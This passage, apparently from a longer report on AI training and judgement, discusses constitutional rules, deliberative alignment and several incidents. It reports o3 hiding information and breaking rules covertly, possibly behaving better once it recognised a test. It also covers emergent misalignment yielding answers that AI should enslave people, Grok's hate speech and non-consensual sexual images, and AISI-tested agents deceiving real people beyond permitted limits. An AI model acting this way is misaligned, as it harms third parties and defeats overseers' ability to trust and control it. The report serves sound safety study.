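2. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
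3. A model compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that better follows a principle.
4. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, as they would with human choices.

Suppose one principle is that a reply should warn people about serious dangers even when they don't want to hear about them. In the honey example, this gives a grader a reason to choose the warning, however pleasant the other reply sounds. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using explicit rules or supervision by models, because these may avoid raters' biases. But a model used as a grader has learned from human text and usually from human preferences, so it may have some of the same biases. To apply the principle here, it must also have learned that honey is dangerous for babies.

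OpenAI calls its much longer set of rules the Model Spec. Its researchers use a method called deliberative alignment to train models to recall relevant rules and reason about them before answering. They first collect examples of a model reasoning with the rules in its prompt, then remove the rules from the prompts and train on those examples. During reinforcement learning, another model that can read the rules grades the answers. This should help with cases the rules don't mention, if the model learns the reasons for a rule as well as its wording.

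Supporters can point to large improvements. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that flattering replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The next month, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that secret rule-breaking and hiding of information by the model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in their tests after they trained it to reason about rules against such behaviour. However, the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Both results predate the leading models of late 2026.

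Rules that are too general can produce politeness without judgement. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, tested 13 models on multiple-choice questions about real personal problems described on Reddit. The best model, a version of GPT-3.5, got 55.2% right, slightly more than GPT-4. In a sample of wrong answers, the most common fault for most models was superficial friendliness, such as recommending tolerance towards people who had harmed someone, however serious the harm.

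The models did worse when Xu and colleagues told them to show high social intelligence. They did better when told to play a disagreeable character than an agreeable one. The researchers suspect that preference training made the models too friendly, but they didn't compare models with and without it. All these models are now old. The test also based its correct answers on the five most popular replies to each Reddit post, so it measured agreement with the preferences of another group of people, Reddit readers.

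### Whose approval counts?

Instructions that developers add to a prompt can override much of what a model has learned about acceptable behaviour. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a software update that had accidentally restored old instructions. The instructions were active for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

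The company attributed this behaviour to instructions telling Grok to be engaging, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and not to fear offending people who are "politically correct" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said these instructions led Grok to put engagement before its core values and to reinforce hate speech that users had already posted. This is an extreme version of the earlier example, in which swearing made a model more likely to suggest poisoning a neighbour's dog, but here the developer had told the model to match the user's tone.

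xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The update may well have triggered the posts, but a model whose training reliably prevented hate speech would not have produced them under those instructions. The old instructions may not have been the only cause, either. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

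A reply can also please the user and harm someone else. Around the start of 2026, users of X had Grok produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the total for men, women and children at about three million over 11 days, including 23,000 images of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced in that period. The estimate for children is based on about 100 images in the sample, so it is less precise than the total.

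The users who asked for these images presumably liked the results and would have rated them highly, but the people in the images had no say in the ratings. A reward based on users' approval therefore couldn't have prevented the harm. It isn't clear that such a reward caused it, since xAI may simply have failed to block the requests.

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and X restricted the feature two days later. Reuters later found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented (*UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act two weeks after Ofcom's (Bellissens, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, 2026). In October, Ofcom had still not decided whether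 X had broken the law. Regulators can represent people whom users' ratings leave out, but here they acted only after millions of images had appeared.

### Bad behaviour that spreads

Later training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. Sturgeon and colleagues produced it with harmful medical advice. Jan Betley and co-authors had shown it in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were seriously objectionable, such as recommending that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

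The researchers also trained a model on similar code in conversations where the user had asked for insecure examples for a computer security class. Its behaviour on other subjects didn't deteriorate, so the code alone wasn't the cause. One explanation is that secretly giving someone flawed code is typical of a malicious assistant, so training a model to do this makes it more likely to answer like one on other subjects too.

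Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in 2025 with bad medical, financial and sporting advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. The same year, OpenAI researchers largely reversed it by training on a few hundred good examples. Good behaviour may therefore spread as well, which would help explain how training on a limited set of principles could improve replies on many subjects. But if narrow training can undo this, a developer who trains a model for a new task needs to retest its general behaviour.

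### When nobody is rating each step

A rater who compares two chatbot replies can read both, but an AI agent, which uses software tools to carry out a task, may take hundreds of steps that nobody reads. The agent needs to judge which steps its users would permit.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found serious failures of this kind in July 2026 while testing agents on computer security tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Some involved deception. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

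| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The most serious attempts failed, partly because a person noticed one of them, and AISI found no resulting harm. The share of runs affected, 8%, is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

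To measure what the models could do, AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The public can't use the models in this form. But the filters are separate from the model, so switching them off shows more clearly the judgement that training had produced. In most runs, that judgement was good enough. In some of the others, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs that had been prepared correctly.

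AISI hadn't told the agents not to mislead people, and says that such instructions hadn't clearly seemed necessary for models with "alignment training". A sensible human contractor wouldn't need them either. The agents may have thought that the people and organisations were simulated, though AISI's evidence on this is mixed. If they did, they failed to recognise their situation, rather than failing to know that they shouldn't mislead people, but the people they approached were still real.

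AISI concludes that the agents took these actions to complete the task. This suggests how training could produce a model that converses well but has bad judgement. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks, and penalise overstepping only in situations they foresaw, the agent will respect limits in other situations only as far as its earlier training generalises. AISI didn't examine the models' training, so this is a hypothesis.

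### Does one fix help with other faults?

If good judgement were a single skill, training a model to avoid one kind of bad reasoning should help it avoid others. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, tested this idea. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to use reasoning to challenge what it already believes, and lists seven ways to fall short:

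- hiding confusion about the basic concepts
- avoiding offence at the expense of the evidence
- repeating common wisdom
- favouring conclusions that fit earlier beliefs
- favouring the user's opinion while reasoning
- holding inconsistent beliefs
- making claims too vague to test

The researchers found promising measures for all of these except vagueness. They then trained models to do well on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training did not help or made the results worse. The two clear exceptions were that training for consistency on conceptual questions reduced confusion, and training for accurate forecasts made forecasts more consistent. Across different system prompts, accuracy in forecasting did not correlate with accuracy in reviewing academic papers.

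One method generalised better than these results suggest. The researchers rewarded a model for mentioning the considerations that appeared in human answers, without penalising it for adding others or reaching a different conclusion. The model then improved considerably on other subjects and measures, apparently because it had learned to reason at greater length. Rewarding the model for giving accurate probabilities for future events also worked well on forecasts, and made it less likely to avoid awkward evidence. But applying the two methods one after the other worked poorly.

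The study is presented as preliminary, and language models did some of the grading. Still, it is evidence that fixing a few prominent faults does not give a model good judgement in general. Developers would probably have to test for each fault separately, and again after each fix.

### Does enforcing one property cost another?

Truth and approval conflict whenever people prefer a falsehood, as in the honey example. Avoiding offence can also make answers less accurate. In a hypothetical example from the truth-seeking study, someone asks for a sport in which men and women would perform equally well on average. A chatbot that avoids mentioning physical differences between the sexes can't design one, even though the request is meant to promote equality.

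But these conflicts are with raters' preferences or a crude rule, and need not be with good judgement. A chatbot can warn the mother about honey and be kind about her lack of sleep. The forecasting reward both improved accuracy and reduced excessive caution, and He and colleagues' abstention rewards did not make their model less accurate when it had to answer. The clearer drawbacks come from training itself, because rewards share a limited total weight, as in the GPT-4o example, and one round of training can undo the benefits of another.

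Researchers could measure these effects by training copies of one model that differ only in their rewards. One copy might be trained on users' ratings, another on ratings from experts who know the facts, and a third on ratings from graders who apply written principles. Researchers would then test each copy separately for truthfulness, consistency and behaviour, using judges who hadn't provided the training ratings. For requests that affect other people, the judges should include people in the same position as those affected. If the copy with the best-behaved replies also made more false statements at several reward weights, that would be evidence of a real trade-off. If a better choice of graders improved both behaviour and truthfulness, the apparent trade-off would have come from the ratings.

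Testing for judgement also requires situations that the training didn't cover. Researchers could give agents tasks with a tempting but improper shortcut, and explicitly forbid the shortcut in only half of them. They would run the tests in closed simulations, with the filters off, and check whether the agents recognised them as tests. Agents that avoided the shortcut only when it was forbidden would be following instructions. If they also avoided it without being told to, in unfamiliar tasks that they took to be real, training would have produced something closer to good judgement.
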